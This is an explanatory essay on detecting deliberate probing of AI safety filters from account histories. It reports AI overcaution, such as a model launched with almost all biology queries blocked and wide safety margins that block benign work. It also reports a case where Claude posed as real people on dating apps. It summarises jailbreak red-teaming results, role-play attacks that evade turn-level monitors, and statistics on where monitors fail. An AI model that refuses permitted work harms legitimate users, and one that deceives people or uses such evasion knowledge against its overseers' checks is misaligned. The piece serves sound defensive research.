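# Account-level detection of deliberate probing of AI safety filters

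## How AI safety filters work and what an account's history adds

Account-level detection means judging a user of an AI model by their past requests as well as the latest one. It supplements the safety filters that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI put around their models. These filters are automated classifiers that check requests or answers and block, reroute or flag those they rate as dangerous. They mainly target help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks.

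Some people probe AI safety filters, sending requests to learn what a filter blocks or how to get past it. They are looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to stop. Other people make borderline use of the model, meaning that their purpose is legitimate but their requests resemble those the filter exists to stop. Examples include a virologist with a failed experiment and an engineer who checks her own company's code for security holes. An attacker and a virologist can send the same message word for word, so the message alone is not enough to tell them apart.

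### The path of one request

When a user asks a current model to troubleshoot an experiment with a respiratory virus, the first obstacle is the model's own training to decline dangerous requests, which applies before any separate filter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of several models on a fixed set of hostile prompts, without the company's production filters. On the high-risk biology prompts, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, because attacker models had written the prompts specifically to beat earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra also still failed to refuse 2.7% of the prompts, which is a lot if a user can keep trying.

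Next, a detector that needs little computation runs on all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the best-documented design, a two-stage system for Anthropic's models. The first stage is a linear probe, which uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing and generating text. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and returns a score for how dangerous the exchange looks. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

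If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes up to a second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and refuses if the result is too high. The first stage can afford to be jumpy. As Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, the system escalates a suspicious exchange instead of refusing it, so a false alarm at the first stage costs the user nothing. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed up about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of 10,000 requests, then, roughly 550 got a second look and 5 met a refusal. The first generation of these classifiers had refused 0.38% of production traffic and added almost a quarter to computing costs; the new system adds about 1%.

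The second stage reads the answer together with the question because attackers had found dangerous exchanges in which neither half looked dangerous on its own. The earlier system could miss these because it used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Red-teamers, people whom a company invites to attack its system so that it can fix the weaknesses, found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the earlier system. Against a single classifier that read both halves together, they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate.

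OpenAI has a similar arrangement but divides the work differently. Its first tier mostly identifies a conversation's topic, and passes anything on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a second model, a "safety reasoner", which classifies the answer by threat type and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI lists help with a respiratory virus experiment among its examples of what it restricts for ordinary users, so the second model would probably block the request in our example.

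When a filter catches a request, the system can block it, reroute it to another model, or silently flag it. Anthropic often reroutes requests. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, most interfaces send cybersecurity requests that the classifiers catch to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. A flag is a record that a detector found a request suspicious, whether or not the system also blocked it. When the flag is silent, the user gets a normal answer and doesn't notice the flag, and the provider keeps the record for later review.

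These filters now matter a good deal commercially. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduces two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has the strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

### The safety margin

Every classifier of this kind produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent people. A better classifier reduces this tradeoff but can't eliminate it, because some dangerous and innocent requests are alike. The usual measure of the harm to innocent people is the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent requests, or of innocent accounts, that a detector flags. These two shares can differ enormously, as explained below.

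Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is unusually frank about how the company struck this bargain for Claude Fable 5, the model it launched in June 2026. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it, which professionals do every day and criminals do too;
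- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other widely available tools already find;
- benign use, such as debugging.

The classifiers are meant to stop requests in the first two categories, but Anthropic set the threshold strictly enough that they also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

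Because of the margin, the filter still blocks a dangerous request that looks slightly safer than it is. The margin also limits what someone gains from a trick that shifts the blocking line slightly, since the trick only gives access to material within the margin, where there is little of value. Anthropic puts the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported up to the end of June in this minor class.

This also disrupts legitimate users' work. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. (That figure counts sessions and covers several subjects, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of requests above.) Biologists were affected most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and that a retrained classifier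 cut biology reroutes by about 85%, but not until August. By contrast, after the report of a bypass led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic accepted more flags on harmless coding work in exchange for a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

A filter with a wide margin blocks many requests that its designers believe to be harmless, so a block in an account's history is weak evidence about the person who triggered it.

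### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary in breadth. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, so an attacker who has one can keep asking questions without having to find a new jailbreak each time. Breadth matters a great deal because serious harm usually takes many steps. It is one of four axes on Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The others are how much the technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how easily it can be turned into a working attack, and how easily others can obtain it.

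Cunningham and colleagues tested their system mainly for resistance to universal jailbreaks. They gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions. It took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight.

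This result should be read with some caution, because no one answered all eight questions in the bounty programme for an earlier two-stage version either. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using substantial effort and automated tools. A clean result shows only that the effort those participants made was not enough.

Anthropic thinks it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning. Neither company offers a proof, but attackers have kept finding ways around defences that used to work, and a classifier that learned from examples can fail on an input unlike any of them. The practical aim has therefore shifted from making jailbreaks impossible to making them hard to find. OpenAI wants an attacker to have to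 "spend considerable time and effort" on finding one.

### From the request to the account

A filter that judges each request alone does little to discourage repeated attempts, because it treats the five-hundredth exactly like the first. A failed attempt takes the attacker a little time and costs whatever the provider charges for the tokens, and then the attacker can try again. The *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests found one high-risk vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts, in a programme that encouraged people to keep trying. One of OpenAI's robustness tests accounts for this persistence by giving the attacker a budget of *n* attempts and passing the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

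Attackers can also learn from retries, because each visible block shows that the last request crossed the filter's line. Companies build this feedback into their own testing. Anthropic runs an automated attacker that can call the protected model up to 400 times, is notified of every block, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. OpenAI showed its outside testers which stage of the safeguards had stopped them, and reports that this let them look for weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would. An ordinary user learns less, but a refusal or a notice of rerouting is still feedback, and a filter with no memory of earlier requests keeps giving it however many times the user tries.

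An account's history makes retries usable as evidence of deliberate probing. A nursing student might well have one question about a toxin blocked, but there are very few innocent explanations for forty blocked rewordings of that question in one evening. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the GPT-4 era, already described how a provider might mark a user as high-risk after repeated blocks and then warn, limit or ban that user. Comparing a new request with stored earlier ones, instead of judging it alone, is called stateful detection.

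A second reason to look at the account is that causing severe harm may take many requests. OpenAI expects people who want to cause severe biological or chemical harm to rely mainly on "persistent probing" for information that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The company worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer of safeguards, because it thinks a real attacker would need repeated help, tailored to each new difficulty. If that is right, the dangerous users are the ones who keep coming back, and a filter that reads one message at a time is poorly suited to detecting them.

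Trajectory Labs, a testing firm under contract to Anthropic, tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards for about 74 hours with over 6,500 requests. The firm found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks. On review, Anthropic concluded that ten of them consisted of requests that its policy allows individually. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective. The damage was limited, since six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit and in the other four the testers needed a second, weaker model to produce one. A harmful purpose therefore may not show up in any single request. A record that joins the requests together at least contains the purpose, but these tests did not address the harder question of whether a detector could distinguish it from ordinary programming work.

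An account's history accumulates the filter's mistakes as well as an attacker's attempts. Suppose a filter flags 0.05% of innocent requests at random. Someone who sends 1,000 innocent requests then has a 39% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.9995^1000), so a rule that treated any flag as a sign of probing would wrongly identify about 39% of such users. In practice, flags are concentrated among people such as virologists and security engineers, while most people never see one. The true rate for accounts could therefore be far above or below 39%, and a provider has to measure it separately. Mistakes about accounts are also more serious than mistakes about requests, because the user can lose access altogether rather than a single answer.

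An account's record can hold every block, reroute and silent flag from the filters, along with the scores behind them. It can also include near misses, which are exchanges that the first stage escalated and the second stage cleared. Based on the figures from the Sonnet 4.5 trial, there would be about a hundred of these for every refusal. The record can also show whether a user gives up, changes the subject or rewords the request after a block. It can show whether requests arrive in bursts or are spread over a working day, and whether their topics fit the account's other activity. Some of the record may be unrelated to the text of any request, such as the payment method and the network the traffic comes from. How much of this a provider has depends on how long it keeps its records, and some customers have agreements under which it stores no prompts or answers.

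An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. A company that builds an app on a model may send requests from thousands of its customers through a single account, where one customer's probing would count against all of them. OpenAI lets such companies attach a "safety identifier" to their traffic so it can attribute a pattern of requests to one end user without affecting the app's other users.

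## Telling deliberate probing from borderline use

A request is probing if the sender's purpose is to learn where a filter starts blocking requests or how to get past it. Providers can't observe that purpose, so they have to infer it from the account's record.

Deliberate probing is sometimes easy to identify. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an AI lab that wanted to train its own model on Claude's reasoning, the working that Claude produces on the way to an answer. The lab sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which techniques would extract the reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then used the ones that had worked in a larger campaign. The safeguards protected Anthropic's product more than the public, but the behaviour is a very clear case of probing because someone who only wanted the answers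 would have no reason to use a different technique in each of 12,000 requests.

Plenty of misuse involves no probing because it never triggers a filter. The same report describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 users, and the apps were advertised as fully human. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of any companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The studio wasn't being blocked, so it had no reason to test the limits, and a detector built to find probing would have found little.

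Borderline use is roughly the reverse of deliberate probing, because the user often hits the filter's limits but has no interest in where they are. An authorised tester, such as one of Anthropic's red-teamers, probes the filter on purpose with the provider's permission. A penetration tester hired to break into a bank's network has the bank's permission, but Anthropic can't see that, so from its side the work is borderline use. Anthropic writes that what separates legitimate work of this kind from harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It expects Fable 5 to block such work until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be trustworthy. An honest penetration tester can therefore collect a long record of blocks in an ordinary week.

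### Behaviour as a stand-in for purpose

The natural place to look for deliberate probing is in what a user does after a block. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes two warning signs. One is a run of near-duplicates of a refused request, which the paper describes as a strong indicator that someone is working towards a jailbreak. The other is a rapid shift in what the user seems to want, such as from general questions to running code or reaching sensitive data.

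Innocent people also reword their prompts and abruptly change the subject. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, found that users who ran into errors or unclear answers consistently restarted the conversation, sometimes with a reworded prompt. Others dropped the topic without comment and asked about something unrelated. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example from students' real logs. A student asked ChatGPT to answer a job-interview question ("why are you qualified..."), and it replied that, as a language model, it had no qualifications or experiences. The student then asked how *they* could answer the question and got an outline, then asked for a sample response and got one. From the messages alone, the student seems to have got around a refusal by rewording, though no safety filter was involved. People who learn that rewording works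 on harmless refusals will also try it on safety blocks, without thinking of it as an attack.

Three finer distinctions look more promising. The first is whether the new wording makes the request clearer or more obscure. An engineer who adds that the login page is her own and pastes in the error message gives the filter more information, while someone disguising a request gives it less. The second is what the user does after a success. People who want an answer generally stop when they have it, but someone studying the filter treats a success as a finding to confirm and then reuse, as the lab with the 12,000 requests did. The third is what stays constant from one request to the next. A person with a problem sticks to it and varies the wording, while a person testing a technique may carry it from topic to topic. These signs are plausible, but a provider would still have to measure how often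 innocent users show them.

### Hard cases

The filter blocks a request from the engineer in the earlier example for help with a security hole in her own product. She rewords it three times, and the fourth version goes through. Under a strict reading of the definition, she is probing, because by the third attempt she is looking for a wording that will get past the filter. It would be odd to call that an attack, and it seems more accurate to say that she wants help and the filter is in the way. Adding true context isn't probing. But if she starts guessing which part of her wording caused the block, and changes it to see what happens, she is probing a little, for an entirely innocent purpose.

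A novelist who asks for a poisoning scene isn't studying a filter, so by definition she isn't probing, but a detector may struggle to tell her from someone who is. Fiction is a well-known disguise, and Clifford mentions requests framed as a script for a play among the jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. The novelist's first message can be identical to an attacker's, but her later messages may differ. A scene can work without a correct dose, so a user who keeps rejecting good scenes because they lack one seems less likely to be a novelist. This is weak evidence, though, because some novelists do care about doses.

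A virology student may have more blocked requests than any other user, particularly from the months when Fable 5 blocked almost all biology. But the blocks fall on many different questions that follow a syllabus or a lab project, and the student seldom returns to a question after it is blocked. A detector that only counts blocks will mistake this for probing.

By contrast, a curious user who tries one trick seen online fits the definition of a prober, because this user wants to know whether the trick works. When it fails, the user goes back to asking about recipes. Some popular tricks don't threaten anything the provider wants to protect. For example, Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, and does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal it.

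The unregistered safety researcher is the most uncomfortable case, because she may probe systematically for weeks and show every sign listed above. Her requests don't reveal that she plans to use the results differently from an attacker, or that she lacks the permission an authorised tester has. Anthropic runs a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A submitted report is decent evidence of good faith, but it arrives after the probing.

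So the definition includes the researcher and the curious user but excludes the dating-app studio. It doesn't classify people by harm, and it shouldn't. An account's history can help show whether someone is studying the filter, but whether that person is dangerous often depends on facts outside the requests, such as an employer, a contract or a false address.

### The biology cases of September 2026

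Five cases in Anthropic's September report illustrate such outside facts. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* gives the version most people will have read, but Anthropic's own account is more careful. Anthropic says that the people involved were working scientists and that it is not asserting they intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, but states its grounds for concern in each case.

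| Research | What the biology filter did | Other grounds that Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work on making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked all the related exchanges | Military research institute; a platform that hid users' locations |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Unsupported region, hidden behind US servers; a privacy email address with an auto-generated username |
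| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Nothing; Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour | A reseller's account with over a dozen customers; proxies shared with accounts that Anthropic had banned |
| Atlas of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Very little, by design | Evasion of regional limits; state-supported research |
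| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Very little, by design | Unsupported region; instructions to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports |

The chikungunya case started with a block in May 2026, but Anthropic did not ban anyone for the block alone. The content and the military institution together led it to investigate, although the filter had already stopped every related exchange. Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where it offers no service. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to another company's model, and had written a test to check that it did. Of everyone in the five cases, these developers come closest to the definition of probing, because they knew where the filter's limits were. Their fallback also defeats a simple rule that counts blocks, which works only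 if people who want dangerous help keep running into the filter at the same provider. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days.

Anthropic says it issued the bans in the two toxin cases under its Supported Regions Policy, which restricts where customers may be. A violation of that policy is much easier to establish than a connection to weapons, because a provider can investigate where traffic comes from but has no comparable way to investigate what a toxin researcher privately intends. Intent is especially hard to investigate because the researcher may not know what the work is for, as Anthropic points out about the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat.

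Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that safe access will require "account and institutional signals". I think the cases support this, though institutional signals are crude. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Affiliation with a suspect institution was a reason to investigate, but usually little of concern turned up.

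### Base rates

Most of what a search turns up can be innocent even when the searcher starts with a suspicious group. The problem gets far worse when a provider screens everybody. Suppose that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to probers. Its detector catches 95% of probers and has a false positive rate of 0.5% for accounts, meaning that it flags one innocent account in 200. Then:

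- probers flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- innocent accounts flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

The detector catches 95 of the 100 probers, but more than 98% of its flags are wrong. Catching all 100 would raise the share of correct flags only to 2.0%. For half the flags to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one innocent account in 10,500, about a fiftieth of its current rate.

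The detector narrowed a million accounts down to about 5,100 and missed only five probers. A flagged account has about a 1 in 54 chance of belonging to a prober, up from 1 in 10,000. That is a good reason to look more closely at the account, but far too weak a basis for closing it.

People who monitor computer networks ran into this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 innocent records, 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure is 58%. If the detector raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 innocent records, at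 most about 2% of its alarms are real.

The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging a positive result. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the true positives among the few sick ones. Axelsson also worried that security staff would stop trusting an alarm that was often wrong. He had found no experiments on them, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that people lose trust well before half of an alarm's warnings are false. An AI provider can reduce reviewer fatigue by having another model do the first round of review, but this doesn't help a wrongly flagged customer if that model is wrong too.

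The share of correct flags also depends heavily on who counts as a prober. Suppose that the 100 probers are the persistent ones, and that another 9,900 people have tried a trick they saw online. If the same detector somehow caught 95% of them too, it would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 probers and about 4,950 innocent accounts. Then 66% of its flags would be correct, although neither the detector nor the serious attackers had changed. A provider could truthfully publish this better number while having caught mostly people like the curious user with the recipes.

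Benchmarks can hide the problem because their designers need enough attacks to study. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note that misuse, though common in benchmarks, is rare in the world. In one of their main datasets, 582 of 1,165 conversations are harmful, almost exactly half. They therefore avoid a popular accuracy score that depends on the proportion of harmful cases, and report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of the harmless conversations. This makes monitors comparable with each other, but a 10% false alarm rate would be far too high for screening a whole platform. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that caught every harmful conversation and flagged 10% of the harmless ones would be right about once in 1,000 flags.

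### How evidence adds up

Base rates make a single flag weak, but an account produces many observations, and they can add up quickly. The tool for adding them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the user is a prober divided by its probability if the user is innocent. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, then says:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

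Suppose that the filter blocks 30% of a prober's requests, 5% of a security specialist's and 0.1% of an ordinary user's. One block multiplies the odds of probing by 0.30 / 0.001 = 300 if the alternative is an ordinary user, but by 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 if the alternative is a specialist. Each request that passes lowers the odds, multiplying them by about 0.70 against an ordinary user and 0.74 against a specialist.

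The choice of comparison makes an enormous difference over a longer history. If the filter blocked six of an account's 20 requests, the evidence for probing is about 5 trillion to 1 when compared with an ordinary user and about 650 to 1 when compared with a specialist. The first ratio shows only that the user isn't ordinary, which is also true of a specialist.

A provider doesn't know in advance which group an account belongs to, so it should consider all the groups together. Suppose the million accounts are made up of 100 probers, 10,000 specialists and 989,900 ordinary users. The table gives the chance that an account belongs to a prober if the filter blocks all of its first few requests, first on the careless assumption that everyone else is an ordinary user, then with the specialists included.

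| Blocks in a row | Chance of probing, specialists ignored | Chance of probing, specialists included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 26% |
| 3 | 99.96% | 68% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 93% |

After two blocks, a provider that left specialists out of its comparison group would be 90% sure that an account belonged to a prober. The true chance is 26%, and 71% of accounts with two blocks belong to specialists. The provider would therefore wrongly suspect the people whose legitimate work looks most like an attack.

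Of course, a provider wouldn't want to pick a fixed number of requests and wait for it. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the standard method for deciding as the evidence comes in. The tester keeps a running product of the likelihood ratios and sets two thresholds. If the product reaches the upper one, the verdict is "prober". If it falls to the lower one, the verdict is "innocent". In between, the tester waits for another observation. The thresholds follow from the error rates that the tester is willing to accept:

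upper threshold = detection rate / false positive rate

lower threshold = (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

For a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, the sequential probability ratio test's two thresholds are 99 and about 1/99. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024), which applies the test to hacked household devices, notes that it needs the fewest observations on average for given error rates.

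In the invented example, a single block of an ordinary-looking account gives a likelihood ratio of 300 and ends the test at once, which is worrying. The test takes longer when it has to distinguish a prober from a specialist. On a logarithmic scale, each block then adds 1.79 and each pass subtracts 0.31, so a prober's score rises by about 0.32 per request (0.3 × 1.79 − 0.7 × 0.31) and takes about 14 requests on average to reach the upper threshold.

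Specialists still far outnumber probers, so even a 1% false positive rate makes about half of all flags wrong. Among 10,000 specialists, 100 would be wrongly flagged, compared with 99 correctly flagged probers. For nine in ten flags to be right, the provider needs an upper threshold of about 900. Because the evidence multiplies, this raises the average number of requests needed only from 14 to about 21, so in theory the provider can protect specialists with little extra delay.

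Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the blocks are independent, but blocks of similar requests aren't. If something about the engineer's bug triggers the filter, her second description of it will probably be blocked too. Suppose that a reworded request has an 80% chance of being blocked whoever sends it. The second block then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the odds, but treating it as independent multiplies them by six again. A provider can reduce this error by counting a cluster of similar requests as one observation, or by measuring how often innocent users get blocked again after rewording. The same calculation can include other evidence, such as the similarity of successive requests or a disagreement between two detectors, if someone has measured how often it occurs in each group.

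### The port-scan precedent

The closest well-tested precedent comes from network security. Before attacking a network, an intruder often contacts many of its addresses to find vulnerable machines, which is called port scanning. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) noticed that scanners can be identified by their failed connections. Most of a scanner's connections fail because it doesn't know which addresses have a working machine, while legitimate visitors usually know which address they need.

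Jung and colleagues applied Wald's test to this difference. Each time an outside computer contacted a new address on the network, they recorded a success or a failure. They assumed that a benign computer succeeds 80% of the time and a scanner 20%, so each failure multiplies the odds of scanning by 4 and each success divides them by 4. With the thresholds at 99 and 1/99, it takes four failures in a row to identify a scanner (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256), since three give only 64. Because some of a scanner's attempts succeed, the theory predicts that it will make 5.4 attempts on average before the test catches it.

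They developed the method on six day-long connection logs from two research laboratories and evaluated it on two more, one from each laboratory. The test caught every scanner that the laboratories' existing system had caught, after an average of 4.0 attempts at one site and 4.3 at the other. None of these scanners contacted more than 16 addresses before it was flagged. At the larger site, leaving out worms and similar traffic, the test found 96% of the scanners, and 96% of its flags were right. The existing system, which waited until a computer had contacted 20 addresses, flagged no innocent computers but found only 15% of the scanners. Another program, which flagged computers that contacted five addresses within a minute, found 13%, and more than a third of its flags were wrong.

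The test wrongly flagged 33 of the 2,811 benign computers at the larger site, a rate of 1.2%, and none of the 96 at the smaller one. Of the 33, 29 were web crawlers, which index sites for search engines, and proxies, which pass on traffic for many users. A crawler really is scanning the site, and Jung and colleagues accept that the site's owner must decide whether to count this as benign. An unregistered safety researcher is a similar case, because they really are probing the filters. A proxy resembles a company account that serves thousands of customers. For both crawlers and proxies, Jung and colleagues suggest requiring more evidence before blocking, or lifting the block automatically after a while.

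An AI provider could not expect similar numbers, mainly because scanners were so common in this data. Among the computers that contacted at least four addresses at the larger site, 14,103 counted as scanners and only 2,811 as benign. When five in six computers are scanners, a false positive rate of 1.2% produces few false flags relative to correct ones. If only one account in 10,000 belonged to a prober, under 1% of the flags from a test with the same error rates would be correct.

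The way the computers were labelled also made the test results look better. Jung and colleagues decided which unidentified computers were scanners by the share of their connections that failed, then evaluated a detector that also relies on failed connections. They call their own argument "nearly circular", but defend it by showing that the suspected scanners behaved much like known attackers in other ways. An AI provider would have the same problem if it labelled accounts as probers because of their blocks and then tested a detector that counts blocks.

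Failure is also a clearer signal on a network than on an AI filter. Almost no benign user in the study ever contacted a dead address, and the 80% success rate was a deliberately cautious assumption, whereas AI filters block borderline users as a matter of policy. Alsaleh and van Oorschot point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that machines and services on modern networks come and go, so a failed connection may mean only that something is switched off. Block rates on AI filters also change whenever a provider retrains a filter. A reroute in a biologist's history means something different after Anthropic's August update than it did in June, and a detector that gives both the same weight is using the wrong likelihood ratio for at least one of them.

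The worst mismatch is that AI attackers learn. Evidence keeps growing against someone who contacts addresses at random, because they go on failing at much the same rate. An AI attacker who adjusts to each block may fail less and less, so the evidence weakens just as the attack begins to work. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) measured a related failure in monitors that add up a harmfulness score turn by turn. These monitors assume that the score rises once an attack begins and stays flat or falls in harmless conversations. That assumption failed in attacks built on role-play, where the individual turns were polite and looked harmless. Across 6,000 conversations with six models, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of those and in 15% of the rest, so an alarm was slightly *less* likely when the jailbreak succeeded, with a likelihood ratio of about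 0.8.

This result is evidence against scoring single conversations, but weaker evidence against scoring accounts. A successful jailbreak may come in the last of fifty conversations, and the filter may have blocked many requests in the other forty-nine. Some of the alarms in the "rest" may also have been correct, if those conversations included failed attacks. Still, a provider using a sequential test has to decide what the user may do before the test reaches a verdict. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004), a follow-up on computer worms, combined an improved version of the test with a limit on how fast a machine could make new connections, to reduce the damage an infected machine could do before the test caught it.

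## Limiting how many attempts an attacker gets

A monitor, meaning a safety filter whose flags go to people for review, can miss most harmful requests and still stop most attackers if each attacker needs many requests and loses access after the first confirmed catch. The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris made this argument in January 2024, in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. At the time, users could jailbreak the leading models into almost any behaviour, and ten years of research on making AI systems robust had brought only slow progress. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted a way to sell access to a dangerous model without first making it robust. Their plan reduces the attacker's query budget, the number of requests an attacker can make before the provider detects the attack and cuts off access.

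### The counting argument

Their main example is a small group of people who want to build a biological weapon but aren't top experts, and who would get stuck without the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would remove biology from the ordinary model's training data and sell a separate biology model, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who have proved their identity. A varied set of automated monitors would score every exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. If the experts found work on a weapon, the provider would ban the customer permanently and refer the case to the FBI. The provider would also permanently ban anyone who attempted a jailbreak.

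The argument has four premises:

1. Serious harm takes many requests, probably hundreds and possibly thousands.
2. The monitors have some chance of catching each harmful request.
3. One confirmed catch ends the attacker's access.
4. Few people try.

Suppose that the experts have time to read only 0.1% of requests. Since nearly all requests are innocent, the monitors can then have a false positive rate of about 0.1% per request. Suppose also that at this setting they catch just 5% of a competent attacker's harmful requests, and that the attacker needs 100 of them. Then:

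chance of a catch = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^100 = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

A monitor that catches only 5% of harmful requests still stops all but about one in 170 attackers. It stops half of them by their 14th request. Small improvements in the catch rate matter a lot because their effect compounds with each request. Raising the rate from 5% to 6.5% makes an attacker about five times less likely to finish.

### How many requests harm takes

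The result depends heavily on the figure of 100. With the same 5% monitor, the chance of a catch falls as follows:

| Harmful requests the attacker needs | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 1 | 5% |

Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge in a footnote that an attacker might need only 1 to 30 requests if the model helped mainly by occasionally offering a very good idea or by pointing to the right source. They doubt that this would help a bioterrorist much, but say it "might be a crux". It seems to be one, because to catch 99% of attackers who need only ten requests, a monitor would have to catch 37% of harmful requests instead of 5%.

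A provider should also leave out requests that an attacker could send to another model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines the uplift from a well-guarded model as what it adds to a weaker model with no safeguards, and concludes that this uplift is large only for hard tasks. If 70 of the 100 requests are easy, the attacker may send those to the weaker model, and the provider would see only the other 30.

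More capable models may shrink the number again, because one instruction to an AI agent can replace a long exchange of questions and answers. In one of the biology cases described earlier, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The effect on the sum is less clear, because the sum counts checks, and a monitor can check every step of an agent's work. The effect depends on whether 100 checks on the same piece of work amount to 100 separate chances to catch it.

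### When misses go together

Multiplying 0.95 by itself 100 times assumes that the misses are independent, meaning that a monitor that has missed an attacker's first 99 requests still has a 5% chance of catching the 100th. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption almost by definition, because whatever fools the monitor once will probably fool it again.

Consider a monitor that never catches 90% of attackers, because they have a technique it can't see through, and catches the other 10% half the time on each request. Its average catch rate is the same as before:

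0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%

But the share of attackers it stops is only about 10%:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^100) ≈ 10%

Out of 200 attackers, about 180 would finish. With independent misses, the expected number is about one.

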